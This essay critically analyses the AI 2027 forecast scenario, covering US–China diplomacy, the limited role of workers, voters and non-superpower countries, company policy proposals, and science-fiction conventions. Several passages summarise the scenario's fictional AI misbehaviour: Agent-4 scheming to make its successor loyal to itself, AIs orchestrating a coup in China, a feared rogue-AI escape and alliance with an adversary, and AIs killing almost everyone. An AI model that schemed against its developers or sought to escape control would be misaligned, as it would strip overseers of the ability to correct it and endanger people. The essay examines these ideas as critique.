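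The United States also departed somewhat from the scenario, in which it keeps tightening its controls on chips. In reality, it repeatedly loosened them and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed Aschenbrenner would be unlikely to do that. The scenario was more accurate about the gap between the two countries. It put DeepCent about six months behind, and in 2026 Chinese models trailed American ones by a modest, fluctuating margin.

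The scenario's forecast of nationalisation has missed so far, but that doesn't refute the scenario. It described one path among many, and China's leaders could still change their minds. The argument that nationalisation is happening in secret is less convincing. A secret programme might go unnoticed for a while, but a single site with most of a country's new AI chips would be difficult to hide, as the diplomats in the story recognise.

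### The Trump–Xi talks

In 2026 the American government both promoted the race and discussed limits on it. In the spring Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Around the same time the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US and China were considering official talks about AI, with Bessent in the lead. In September President Trump was still declaring that whoever wins AI wins.

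That month, after a summit with Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Despite the dialogue's name, the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

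The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any, and the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

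These steps are small, since none of the reported terms would slow AI development in either country or let each side inspect what the other was doing. But in *AI 2027*, American diplomats turn China away in August 2027, while the actual American and Chinese presidents had put AI on their agenda almost a year before that date.

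## What part do workers and the public play?

Most Americans in *AI 2027* dislike what OpenBrain is doing. In July 2027 the company's net approval (the share of people who approve minus the share who disapprove) is −35 percent. The White House knows how unpopular AI is but does not change course, and for most of the story the public's disapproval has no effect.

The table lists the points at which ordinary people appear in *AI 2027* and gives each appearance a role, to show how much influence they have. People are a cause if their actions change later events, victims if events harm them, recipients if somebody gives them something, and background if they protest or worry with little effect. Two rows say "labour" because people there do work that the AIs depend on, which fits none of these roles.

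| When | What happens | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Junior programmers struggle to find work | Victims |
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Background |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain spends billions of dollars on people who record themselves doing long tasks, and trains Agent-2 on the results | Labour |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain's net approval is −35 percent | Background |
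| August 2027 | The White House uses job training and unemployment insurance to "placate" the public | Recipients |
| October 2027 | An insider leaks the memo about Agent-4, and a public backlash follows | Cause |
| October 2027 | Protests by OpenBrain's employees save their chief executive's job | Cause |
| October 2027, slowdown ending | Public pressure helps persuade the committee to slow down | Cause |
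| Late 2027, slowdown ending | Activists "talk about UBI and open source" (UBI is universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone) | Background |
| Late 2027, slowdown ending | Congress approves a few payments to displaced workers | Recipients |
| March 2028, slowdown ending | Most voters want AI to stop | Background |
| July 2028, slowdown ending | Public support helps bring about a treaty with China | Cause |
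| 2029, slowdown ending | People live on a basic income or do makeshift government jobs | Recipients |
| 2030, slowdown ending | Protests in China lead to a coup that AIs have planned | Cause, in appearance |
| November 2027, race ending | Most Americans favour talks with China, and the President refuses | Background |
| 2028, race ending | Displaced workers build robot factories on an AI's instructions | Labour |
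| 2029, race ending | Most people collect a luxurious basic income | Recipients |
| 2030, race ending | The AIs kill almost everyone | Victims |

Some of these labels are debatable. The displaced workers of 2028 earn "eye-popping salaries", for instance, so another reader might call them recipients.

The story contains no trade unions or labor strikes. The only workers who change events are OpenBrain employees. An insider's leak leads Congress to issue subpoenas, and the staff can protect their chief executive because the White House needs them. Programmers who lose their jobs to Agent-1 have no such leverage. Real employees have also tried to influence events. Nolan reported in July 2026 that 1,200 had appealed to Washington.

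The narrator uses "placate" for the public, for hawks in Washington, who are satisfied by tighter export controls, and for allied governments, which the Americans have kept quiet with glimpses of obsolete models. The word describes how the White House treats anyone outside its small circle, and the narrator doesn't seem to admire that treatment, so the word isn't strong evidence that the writers look down on the public.

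### One backlash, two votes

Public pressure has its greatest effect in the vote to slow down. The narrator of *AI 2027* attributes the result to "immense public pressure" and the committee members' own fears of misalignment. But the leak and the backlash happen before the story divides, so the members who vote to press on in the race ending have faced the same angry public. The pressure therefore helps make a slowdown possible, but it can't explain why only one committee slows down, which depends on two people's judgment.

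Afterwards the public loses influence over events. The President and the chief executive promise to take safety seriously, but nobody is satisfied. Some people want AI shut down and others want to race faster, and the narrator says they can't agree on "an exact complaint". By March 2028 most voters want AI to stop, but every candidate promises some mixture of beating China and staying safe.

The table understates the influence the public has when leaders expect it to object. When the committee members argue about whether Safer-3 should advise election campaigns, they give both major parties the same access, partly because they expect Congress, the courts and the public to object to anything else. This influence doesn't require protest, but it lasts only while the committee fears the public, and the AIs soon help to manage public opinion. In May 2028 a smaller version of Safer-4 goes on general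 release with instructions to improve how people feel about AI. The Vice President, who trailed badly in March, leads by five points in September. The treaty with China also helps him, so the AI is only part of the explanation.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, nobody controls Agent-5, but its copies in the government manage the economic transition so well that people are "happy to be replaced." By 2029 many managers and political leaders only pretend to do their jobs, and anyone who is still frightened can post angry messages that have no effect.

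### Eight percent in paid work

Voters play a larger part at the start of *AI 2040*. AI dominates the 2028 election, and both presidential candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail", a line quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog. The following year the President calls for an end to the race, so voters are part of the cause. The reader still thought the politics needed more work, because the scenario leaves out the possibility that candidates competing to sound toughest on unpopular companies might simply promise to nationalise them.

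After the treaty, people mostly receive benefits. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, compared with a little under half of the population today. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario's figure of 60 million AI agents running continuously at 20 times human speed in 2033. That is as much thinking time as 1.2 billion people who never sleep, or about seven times the American workforce. The citizen's dividend replaces wages, and according to a footnote in the scenario, the average person's real wealth grows an estimated 200-fold during the 2030s.

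The 8 percent is a prediction, not a target, but the AI Futures Project calls Plan A its "positive vision", and hardly anyone in it needs a job. Gene Sperling, who once ran the White House's National Economic Council, objects to this way of thinking. He argues in *On AI* (Sperling, 2026) that technology leaders pitched basic income as a way to "accept and cope with" permanent joblessness instead of preventing it, and he regards AI dividends as a new version of the same idea. He wants full employment to be the goal.

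The two sides disagree mainly about what the machines will be able to do. If AI and robots could do nearly every job better and more cheaply, full employment would mean paying people for work that nobody needed, like the makeshift government jobs in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. If many jobs still needed people, a government that settled for dividends would be giving up on full employment too early. Sperling's point about dignity is stronger and holds in either case, because a payment doesn't give its recipient anything to do.

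Dividends also affect who has power. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* compares the United States to "an impoverished country sitting atop giant oil fields", because almost all government revenue comes from the AI companies. Political scientists have long argued that rulers who live on oil money have less reason to listen to their people because they don't need to tax them. Citizens living on a dividend would still be able to vote, but they couldn't strike, and refusing to pay tax would have little effect because they would pay so little.

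### What the companies offer workers

AI companies have begun to publish plans for the workers their products may replace. The best-known is OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of "people-first policy ideas" released in April. It assumes that superintelligence is coming and that small changes to existing policy won't be enough.

OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, safety-net programmes that respond quickly when people lose work, and faster construction of the electrical grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). AI companies would help pay for the fund, which would give every American a stake in growth from AI and pay citizens directly (Small, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*, 2026). Employers would try out four-day weeks at full pay, and the government would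 shift taxes from payrolls to capital gains. Payroll taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, so if machines replaced a large share of workers, both programmes would lose revenue just as more people came to depend on them.

These proposals would give workers money, time or protection. OpenAI also asked for comments, described its ideas as a starting point for the democratic process and offered research grants of up to $100,000. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox. The public could comment, but the company set the questions, sorted the replies and chose whom to fund.

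Critics focused on OpenAI's motives. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reported a charge that the paper was a cover for "regulatory nihilism". *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) pointed out that the paper appeared while OpenAI faced growing competition and a coming stock market listing, and that it cast the company, as usual, as humanity's responsible guide to superintelligence. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* also expected self-interest, but found the paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything from government, and regretted that politicians had left such thinking to the companies causing the disruption. Both reactions are fair, because a wealth fund might be good policy even if a company proposed it to improve its image, but a company is unlikely to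 propose that workers should have a say in whether it builds the technology.

Other companies have written along similar lines. Anthropic's June economic policy framework (2026) identifies the central challenge as "making sure the gains are widely shared", not stimulating growth. A month later, two economists at Google DeepMind took a somewhat different approach. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies for their effect on people's welfare and on "agency and democratic empowerment". The second test matters because a policy, such as a dividend set by somebody else, could easily make people richer without giving them more control over their lives.

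### Two futures for 2030

Unions took part in a different exercise, held in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, met there with the Windfall Trust and 46 invited participants. About a third of the participants came from industry, including frontier AI companies. Most of the others came from unions and civil society groups, and a few represented international and development institutions.

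*Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (Partnership on AI, 2026) reports that American employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025. Economists and others dispute how many of those cuts AI caused, because companies that overhired during the pandemic may be using it as an excuse.

The participants worked with two invented versions of 2030, based partly on modelling by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the "Slow" future, AI improves more and more slowly and mostly affects office work. People work fewer hours than they want, take contract jobs and earn less predictable incomes. The unemployment rate barely rises, because American statistics count someone with a few hours of paid work a week as employed, so politicians could miss the damage for years. In the "Fast" future,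 AI and robotics advance more quickly than they do now. Jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, the gains go to people who own assets, and the tax and welfare systems can't adapt in time.

Both futures centre on what happens to people at work, and neither, as described, includes an AI takeover or a race with China. The organisers used them for planning rather than forecasting. Participants asked which steps would be worth taking in 2026 whichever future arrived, so they did not have to agree on which was likelier.

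Small groups revised a starter list of proposals, added their own and then voted. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) reports what drew the most support. In the discussions about the United States, participants favoured:

- taxing the wealth that AI creates, through capital gains and corporate taxes
- bringing more workers under collective agreements, perhaps through bargaining for a whole industry at once or promises by employers not to campaign against unions
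- making unemployment insurance more generous and available to more people
- extending programmes such as Medicare and Social Security towards services that don't depend on having a job, since there might be no time to set up new ones
- training many more people through community colleges and apprenticeships

Participants in the global discussions put more emphasis on open-source models trained on local data and in local languages. They also wanted governments to require worker protections when buying AI, and workers to have a say in how companies develop and use it.

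Several of these requests overlap with OpenAI's. The bargaining proposals are different in kind, because a union with a contract can refuse a change at work and a dividend gives its recipient no such power. The summary does not include individual votes, and the meeting's confidentiality rule prevents anyone from attributing a view to a particular speaker, so readers cannot tell whether the AI companies supported collective bargaining or were outvoted.

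Participants also disagreed with one another. Some wanted triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance when conditions worsened, while others replied that governments have only built such systems after a crisis. Some of the Americans opposed government ownership stakes in AI companies. In the global discussions, participants objected most strongly to pausing AI agents already in use so that officials could review their effects, because they thought it better to deal with the risks before release. Many also worried that their proposals were too small for the Fast future.

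*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* gives the public a stronger position than any of these proposals. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and there was "strong public buy-in". The public could withhold permission for the whole project, a power it never has in *AI 2027*.

### Responses to the EU AI Act

Members of the public have already taken part in the debate over an AI law. After the European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, it invited comments, and Onur Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 of the responses as evidence of sociotechnical imaginaries. According to the summary in *The Stories We Govern By*, he found that respondents disagreed about what AI is, how it relates to society, politics and law, whether law can or should steer technology, and how far lawmakers should intervene in scientific and technical disputes.

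Stakeholder groups described the problems differently, and they disagreed with the lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect the rules. *AI 2027* is therefore realistic when it shows people failing to agree on a complaint. In the story, though, disagreement makes the public ineffective, while a consultation gives officials many separate, reasoned objections that don't have to add up to one demand.

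Consultations favour organisations with staff who can read a draft law, so the 302 responses are not a representative sample of European opinion. Bakiner's findings show what the respondents thought, but not that they changed the law. They do show that people outside governments and AI companies had ideas about how to govern the technology, and that legislators asked for those ideas before the rules were final.

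### "Basically the only actor that can stop them"

One defense of the small parts *AI 2027* gives workers and voters is that they would have little influence in a fast transition. Much of this argument is in the story itself. In February 2027 OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed partly because the branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them". Secrecy keeps everyone else out until the leak. An election campaign or a union drive takes months or years, which is too slow when the AIs improve every week. Refusing to work would also put little pressure on a company that can run more copies of Agent-3.

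The Washington workshop supports this reply. Experienced union and civil society leaders had two days to prepare for a fast future, and many of them doubted that their ideas were big enough for it. The workshop's Fast future was much slower than *AI 2027*, in which most of the important events happen within a year.

However, the reply depends on how fast events move, which the writers are unsure about. At the slowest pace they consider plausible, the events of 2027 would last until the end of 2031, long enough for a presidential election, a round of midterms and several rounds of wage bargaining.

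The point about replacing workers is also weaker for manual workers. In 2028, in both endings, the AIs can design advanced robots but still need people to build the factories that make them. New recruits work in shifts around the clock, with AIs telling them how to install each piece of equipment. If they stopped, the military build-up in both countries would slow. A threatened strike led Truman to seize the steel mills. A strike in the robot factories might fail, because the pay is high and, in the race ending, because the strikers could all be talking to Agent-5, which is very persuasive. But it would have been a believable scene, and it would have put workers at the centre of the plot while the AIs still needed them.

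## What part do other countries play?

Besides the United States and China, *AI 2027* names five countries: Taiwan (which Beijing claims), Britain, Russia, India and Israel. That count covers the story up to October 2027, both endings, the footnotes and the appendices. Europe, the Middle East, Africa and South America appear only as regions. South-East Asia, Japan and South Korea never appear. The race ending doesn't name a third country.

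| Place | What happens | Effect on the story |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | It makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips. China considers a blockade or an invasion. | Both powers plan around it, but nobody in Taiwan makes a decision |
| Britain | OpenBrain keeps it "in the dark" about Agent-2 and Agent-3 | None |
| Five Eyes allies (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with America) | In August 2027 they get useful information and limited access to Agent-3 | None |
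| Russia | It fails to steal Agent-2, spreads propaganda against AI in America, joins calls for a pause and later hints at "strategic countermeasures" | Its propaganda bots strengthen the October backlash |
| India and Israel | They join the calls for a pause | None |
| Europe | Its leaders accuse America of "creating rogue AGI", hold summits and later call for an AI effort of their own | None |
| Middle East, Africa and South America | They "watch uneasily" in February 2028 | None |
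| Developing countries | Poverty ends in 2029 | They receive aid |

Russia affects the plot more than any other outside country because its bots help inflame the public anger that makes a slowdown possible. The European-led summits of October 2027 achieve less, although they are the largest joint action by outsiders in the story. The Oversight Committee then hears arguments about Agent-4's behaviour and DeepCent's progress, but the narrator does not report anyone mentioning the summits.

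Other countries mostly watch. In the race ending, "the rest of the world watches the buildup in horror". In the slowdown ending, the Middle East, Africa and South America watch while "recognizing their growing irrelevance in global affairs". That one sentence covers more than two billion people. The word "recognizing" implies that the narrator agrees these regions are becoming irrelevant, whereas the narrator leaves room for doubt by writing that the technology industry "insists" AGI is inevitable.

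### Does a forecast have to include everyone?

*AI 2027* can be defended for focusing on a few countries, since it sets out to predict events and presents its story as "one of many possible futures". A forecast of who builds AGI first can leave out most of the countries that AGI will affect. A history of the first atomic bomb also concentrates on a few laboratories, although a good one covers the Belgian Congo, which supplied most of the Manhattan Project's uranium.

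This defence works fairly well for Africa and South America in the chapters on 2027. It works less well for countries that help determine who reaches AGI first. Taiwan is the most obvious example. The Dutch company ASML is also the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. The White House tightens its export controls in August 2027, and the new rules would be hard to enforce without the help of those governments, but the story includes no negotiation with them.

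The scenario's own figures also leave room for another contender. American companies and China together hold 80 percent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, so the remaining 20 percent, twice China's share, must belong to everybody else.

The other 20 percent of the world's computing power might not count for much, because it is presumably spread across dozens of countries with no common project, whereas China has put almost all of its chips under one company and has stolen an advanced model. Europe's leaders call for an independent effort in February 2028, but by then OpenBrain controls half of the total. If they had pooled their chips with others in the autumn of 2027, they might still have failed, but a forecast about who wins should have included the attempt.

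Taiwan could also have held back chips until OpenBrain shut down Agent-4. Its government would probably never try this, since it depends on American weapons to deter China. But AI 2027 would have been more informative if it had explained this in a sentence instead of leaving Taiwan silent.

One footnote gives weaker powers a larger role. American intelligence agencies fear that a rogue AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary, and the footnote compares this with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés fled the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, allied with Tlaxcala and other rival cities, and returned with a mostly native army to destroy the capital. The comparison implies that the choices of smaller states can decide a contest between larger ones. In the story itself, however, no AI makes an offer to Moscow or Delhi, and in both endings the American and Chinese AIs bargain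 only with each other.

### The world after superintelligence

*AI 2027* also continues well after somebody builds AGI. By 2029, its slowdown ending is a forecast about the whole world, so the argument that a forecast can be selective no longer justifies what it leaves out.

The ending deals with global poverty in one sentence, crediting its elimination to a universal basic income and "foreign aid". With growth as fast as the story describes, a small fraction of America's income would pay for this. It is less clear that Americans would agree to pay. Less than a month before the scenario appeared, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83 percent of the programmes run by its main aid agency. In the story, the Oversight Committee avoids deciding whether its AI should serve all humans or only Americans. The writers may be right that such a rich country would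 become generous, but they don't explain why it would.

In 2030, after AIs orchestrate a bloodless coup in China, the narrator adds that "similar events play out in other countries". Read literally, this half-sentence means that superintelligent AIs help bring down an unknown number of governments. Countries then join a world government with "United Nations branding but obvious US control", and the story includes no objection from any of them. Safer-4, the American AI, says it will one day help fill the universe with colonies of "Americans and their allies".

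The scenario doesn't recommend any of this, and "branding" is plainly sarcastic. Still, it explains over several pages how American committee members might share or seize power, and says almost nothing about how Brazil or Nigeria comes to accept the result.

Other countries do more in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's second scenario. Most of them join the treaty, and companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The project still attributes the delay of superintelligence to "decisive action on the part of the US and Chinese governments".

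Mongolia and Canada matter because of where they are. Mongolia would host America's new data centres partly so that China could destroy them if the treaty failed. A government might accept that in return for enough investment, but it would have to persuade the people living nearby, which South Korea's government failed to do when it tried to put nuclear waste in Buan.

### Amodei's promise to poorer countries

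*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of an AI company, gives poorer countries more space than *AI 2027* does, including a section on economic development and poverty. Amodei writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else. He is optimistic that new medicines would reach poor countries quickly, and hopeful, though less confident, about their economies. His dream is for developing economies to grow by 20 percent a year. At that rate, average income in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from his estimate of about $2,000 a person to roughly $12,400 in ten years, about China's level when he was writing.

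Such writing is open to the obvious criticism that it presents poorer countries as beneficiaries rather than authors. Amodei's evidence for fast growth is the record of several East Asian economies, including South Korea under Park Chung Hee, that grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century. He credits their economic planners, then suggests that AI "finance ministers and central bankers" in their place could do as well or better.

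He asks how to get governments to adopt such systems without violating their right to self-determination, and he expects some to be sceptical. In his account, governments can refuse, but he doesn't imagine them proposing an alternative.

The section on peace and governance in Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" gives other countries a similar choice. He wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority, and to share AI's benefits with countries that support its strategy, an offer he compares to Atoms for Peace. The comparison is apt, but it weakens the charge against him, because countries that receive a technology can still decide what it is for, as South Korea did with nuclear power after joining Atoms for Peace.

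### Futures written elsewhere

A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) finds that national AI strategies across the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, tend to share two priorities. One is economic development, which continues the digital programmes that many of these countries started in the early 2000s. The other is economic security, which means owning some of the inputs to AI, training people at home and depending less on foreign suppliers.

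These priorities resemble South Korea's "atoms for development" much more than *AI 2027*. Like "atoms for development", they don't require a country to build superintelligence, or to be the first to build anything. The emphasis on security is also relevant to Imbong's objection that scholars treat every country as free to imagine its own future. The governments writing these strategies seem well aware that they are not entirely free, since one of their aims is to reduce their dependence.

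In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The series of global AI summits had begun in England in 2023 with the AI Safety Summit, and this was the first held in a developing country. *AI and the Global South* (2026), a paper from the South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, presented the New Delhi summit as an opening for international cooperation and urged developing countries to write flexible rules that suit their own needs and capacities. In *AI 2027*, India's only action is to join European-led summits, which the scenario sets twenty months after the New Delhi summit.

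Access to models is a common concern. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* describes proposals from a workshop with participants from rich and poor countries. One would create an "AI Public Infrastructure Initiative", modelled on India's Unified Payments Interface, a public system that lets people send money instantly between banks. Countries would share datasets, models and the software connections needed to use them, and adapt them for farming, health or education. The proposal prioritises data in many languages and models that need few resources.

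Access to shared models could help other countries a great deal if AI spreads gradually and cheap models are good enough for most purposes. It would help much less in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself and a country with excellent access to shared models could still have no influence over Agent-4.

Claire Melamed, a vice president of the United Nations Foundation, and Paul Ladd, who works for the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, give a fuller account of AI and development in *People, Power, and AI*, published in June 2026. They observe that two narratives dominate the debate in UN circles. One is that frontier AI is so dangerous that somebody, often the companies themselves, must control it carefully. The other is that AI is so promising that the priority should be removing the barriers that keep it from the Global South.

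Melamed and Ladd focus more on what lies between these positions and sketch two futures. In "breakthrough", AI speeds up growth, improves public services and makes knowledge easier to share. In "breakdown", it widens inequality, takes important decisions away from the public, destroys trust in information and fuels climate change. The outcome depends on many policy choices, such as whether governments tax the gains from AI and support people who lose work. Every government faces such choices, whereas the story in *AI 2027* splits on a single vote in Washington.

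They also argue that staying out of the AI race offers little protection, because countries that adopt AI late would miss many of its benefits but could still suffer its harms while being "locked into consuming systems built elsewhere". Investment in AI is concentrated in the United States. In 2025 AI companies received more than 60 percent of the world's venture capital, and three-quarters of that, or at least 45 percent of the total, went to American firms.

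Melamed and Ladd warn that evidence on AI's effects is incomplete and that the effects vary widely between countries. They deliberately leave out autonomous weapons and existential risk, so their futures can't show that *AI 2027* is wrong about a takeover. Their paper also resembles the scenario in who wrote it. It is about development, but Melamed and Ladd work for a foundation and for a UN commission that mainly serves Europe and North America.

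*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) doesn't fit neatly into either of the two narratives. Its lead author, Cecil Abungu, is Kenyan, and a Canadian think tank published it. The title implies that the governments of poorer countries have a stake in the most advanced systems, whereas in *AI 2027* they recognise their own irrelevance.

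### Remote workers, miners and English speakers

When a scenario leaves out a country, it also leaves out what happens to the people who live there. *AI 2027* calls its July 2027 chapter "The Cheap Remote Worker", after a model that OpenBrain sells to the public. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and the narrator reports only a one-point rise in unemployment, apparently in the United States. India's technology industry employs more than five million people, and the Philippines has more than 1.5 million in call centres and other outsourced office work, much of it for American clients. Those clients could buy the new model and end their contracts without consulting anyone in the Philippines.

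If AI took a quarter of those jobs too, more than 1.6 million people would lose their jobs. Both countries would also lose some of the dollars they use to pay for imports and foreign debt. Melamed and Ladd expect serious social and political consequences wherever a large young population already struggles to find work and AI makes it harder. The White House in the story can offer Americans job training and unemployment insurance. A poorer government would face the same shock with less money and no share in OpenBrain's profits.

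The scenario includes the people who produce training data, but a footnote prices their work at $100 an hour. For the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers, each working 2,000 hours a year, this comes to $4 billion. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who had labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour. At $2 an hour, OpenBrain's 40 million hours would cost $80 million. The higher wage may be realistic, since OpenBrain wants recordings of people completing long and presumably skilled projects rather than labelled text. But if all the data workers earn $100 an hour, the questions of where they live and whether they could bargain for more don't arise.

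Minerals could give some poorer countries bargaining power. According to an appendix on the robot economy, the first robot factories would depend on human mines until superintelligent AIs had found new deposits and perhaps begun mining the seabed. The appendix doesn't mention where those human mines are. The Democratic Republic of Congo produces most of the world's cobalt, Chile is the largest producer of copper, and Indonesia mines more nickel than any other country. In 2020 Indonesia stopped exporting raw nickel ore so that companies would build their smelters there. Its government could try something similar in 2028, when America and China both urgently need metal and neither can yet do without human miners. It might fail, because the two powers are heavily armed and the AIs would soon find other sources, but the robot economy would need Indonesia's cooperation for a year or so.

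Language is the easiest omission to miss for someone reading the scenario in English. When OpenBrain cuts the link between Agent-4's copies, the copies have to send "English messages to each other in Slack, just like us". The "us" is presumably people who work in English-speaking offices. The safety plan in the slowdown ending then relies on reading the reasoning of AIs that "think in English". This makes sense for a laboratory in San Francisco, but an inspector from Indonesia or Brazil would need fluent English to check that reasoning, or would have to trust another AI's translation.

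## How does science fiction shape the scenarios?

*AI 2027* was meant to predict events accurately, but it is written as a thriller, and the conventions of thrillers and science fiction affect what happens in it as well as how it reads. For example, a story can follow only a few characters, which is one reason it has so little room for other countries. Its writers openly credit Scott Alexander, who rewrote their material "in an engaging style", with the fun parts and themselves with the boring ones.

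### Six conventions

AI 2027 slows down as the crisis approaches, as thrillers do near the climax. Its chapters on 2025 and 2026 each cover several months, while every month of 2027 gets its own chapter, with titles such as "February 2027: China Steals Agent-2". The writers also have a forecasting reason for this, since they expect AI progress to speed up and each month to hold more events. Their foreshadowing is harder to defend as forecasting. In the race ending, the narrator says that December 2027 was "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future, which only someone who already knows the ending could say.

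AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. Its rival, DeepCent, stands in for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. The two companies turn a crowded industry into a contest between two characters. Other American companies appear, but none takes the lead.

In AI 2027, an AI called Agent-4 schemes against its makers by planning to make its successor loyal to itself, and "It gets caught." In a footnote, the writers say they think it "very plausible that such scheming would not be caught". The memo, leak and vote that follow all depend on this discovery, which the writers regard as far from certain.

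Agent-4 is also a single character made of 300,000 copies. The writers defend this in another footnote, arguing that the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation and have fewer factions. This is a prediction about AI, but it also gives the story a villain that acts as one. The writers don't always follow the genre, though. In many older stories about AI takeover, the machine escapes from its data centre, but Agent-4 stays put because an escape would probably attract attention.

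AI 2027 includes a whistleblower, whose warning is reported in October 2027 under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". Whistleblowers are stock figures in thrillers, but the scenario's lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had lived through something similar. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and he later joined other current and former employees of AI companies in an open letter asking for the right to warn the public.

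The scenario then splits on a committee vote. In one version the committee "votes 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4", and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. A forecaster would normally put a probability on each branch, but the writers say only that the "race" ending seemed the most plausible to them.

Both endings of AI 2027 include the settlement of space. In the slowdown ending, "The rockets start launching", and people settle the solar system. In the race ending, robots go without us, leaving behind an Earth of laboratories where bioengineered creatures, as different from humans as corgis are from wolves, sit in offices approving of everything. Its last sentence predicts a "glorious future", a phrase of Sam Altman's quoted in the introduction, "but not with us". The conflict over who controls AI could be resolved without space travel, but AI 2027 explains the expansion as a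 source of resources for a growing machine economy.

*AI 2027* also has characters who think AI progress sounds like science fiction. In May 2027, that is partly why most people underestimate its pace, and by October "Things that sound like science fiction keep happening in real life." Readers who find the story far-fetched thus see characters who share their doubts proved wrong. The device is clever, but it would work equally well in a story about something implausible, so it isn't evidence for the forecast.

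### Good, Vinge and the wall across the future

The scenarios' central plot, runaway AI, is much older than Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). According to *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critical overview of speculation about AI, the computer scientist John von Neumann considered the idea in the mid-1940s and rejected it. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker, set out the standard argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He wrote that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was "docile" enough to tell them how to control it.

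The sequence from Agent-1 to Agent-5 turns this argument into a plot, and the story goes wrong when the condition Good attached to the argument fails. Good, a statistician, had met this idea in science fiction, and he wrote in the same paper that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew.

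Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote novels, including *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which researchers awaken a malevolent superintelligence. In 1993 he told a symposium sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity. He also described its effect on his fellow novelists, who felt "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not write convincingly about characters much cleverer than themselves.

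In its account of October 2027, *AI 2027* reaches the point where Vinge concluded that the story becomes unknowable. It describes what follows as guesswork about the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, and compares this to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. It continues because an abstract claim that the AI would somehow find a way to win would, in its view, throw away much of the value of the exercise. Everything after the vote therefore deserves less trust than what comes before it, though it is written just as confidently.

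Grba objects that science fiction can make certain concepts canonical whether or not they are valid, crowding out alternatives. Grba also argues that fictional AI can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid predictions, because its writers design it as popular drama. The first objection is sound, since engineers who grew up on stories about one all-powerful machine may be slower to imagine thousands of modest ones. The second objection doesn't apply to Good's argument, which resembles a story but has premises that researchers can test. They can measure whether AI speeds up AI research, and whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

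### Marcus on the thriller

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the best-known attack on the scenario's form in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him spot the literary techniques. Marcus calls the scenario fiction that looks like science, in the manner of Michael Crichton, and suggests that Netflix should buy the rights. His main criticism is that the scenario persuades through narrative technique rather than forecasting.

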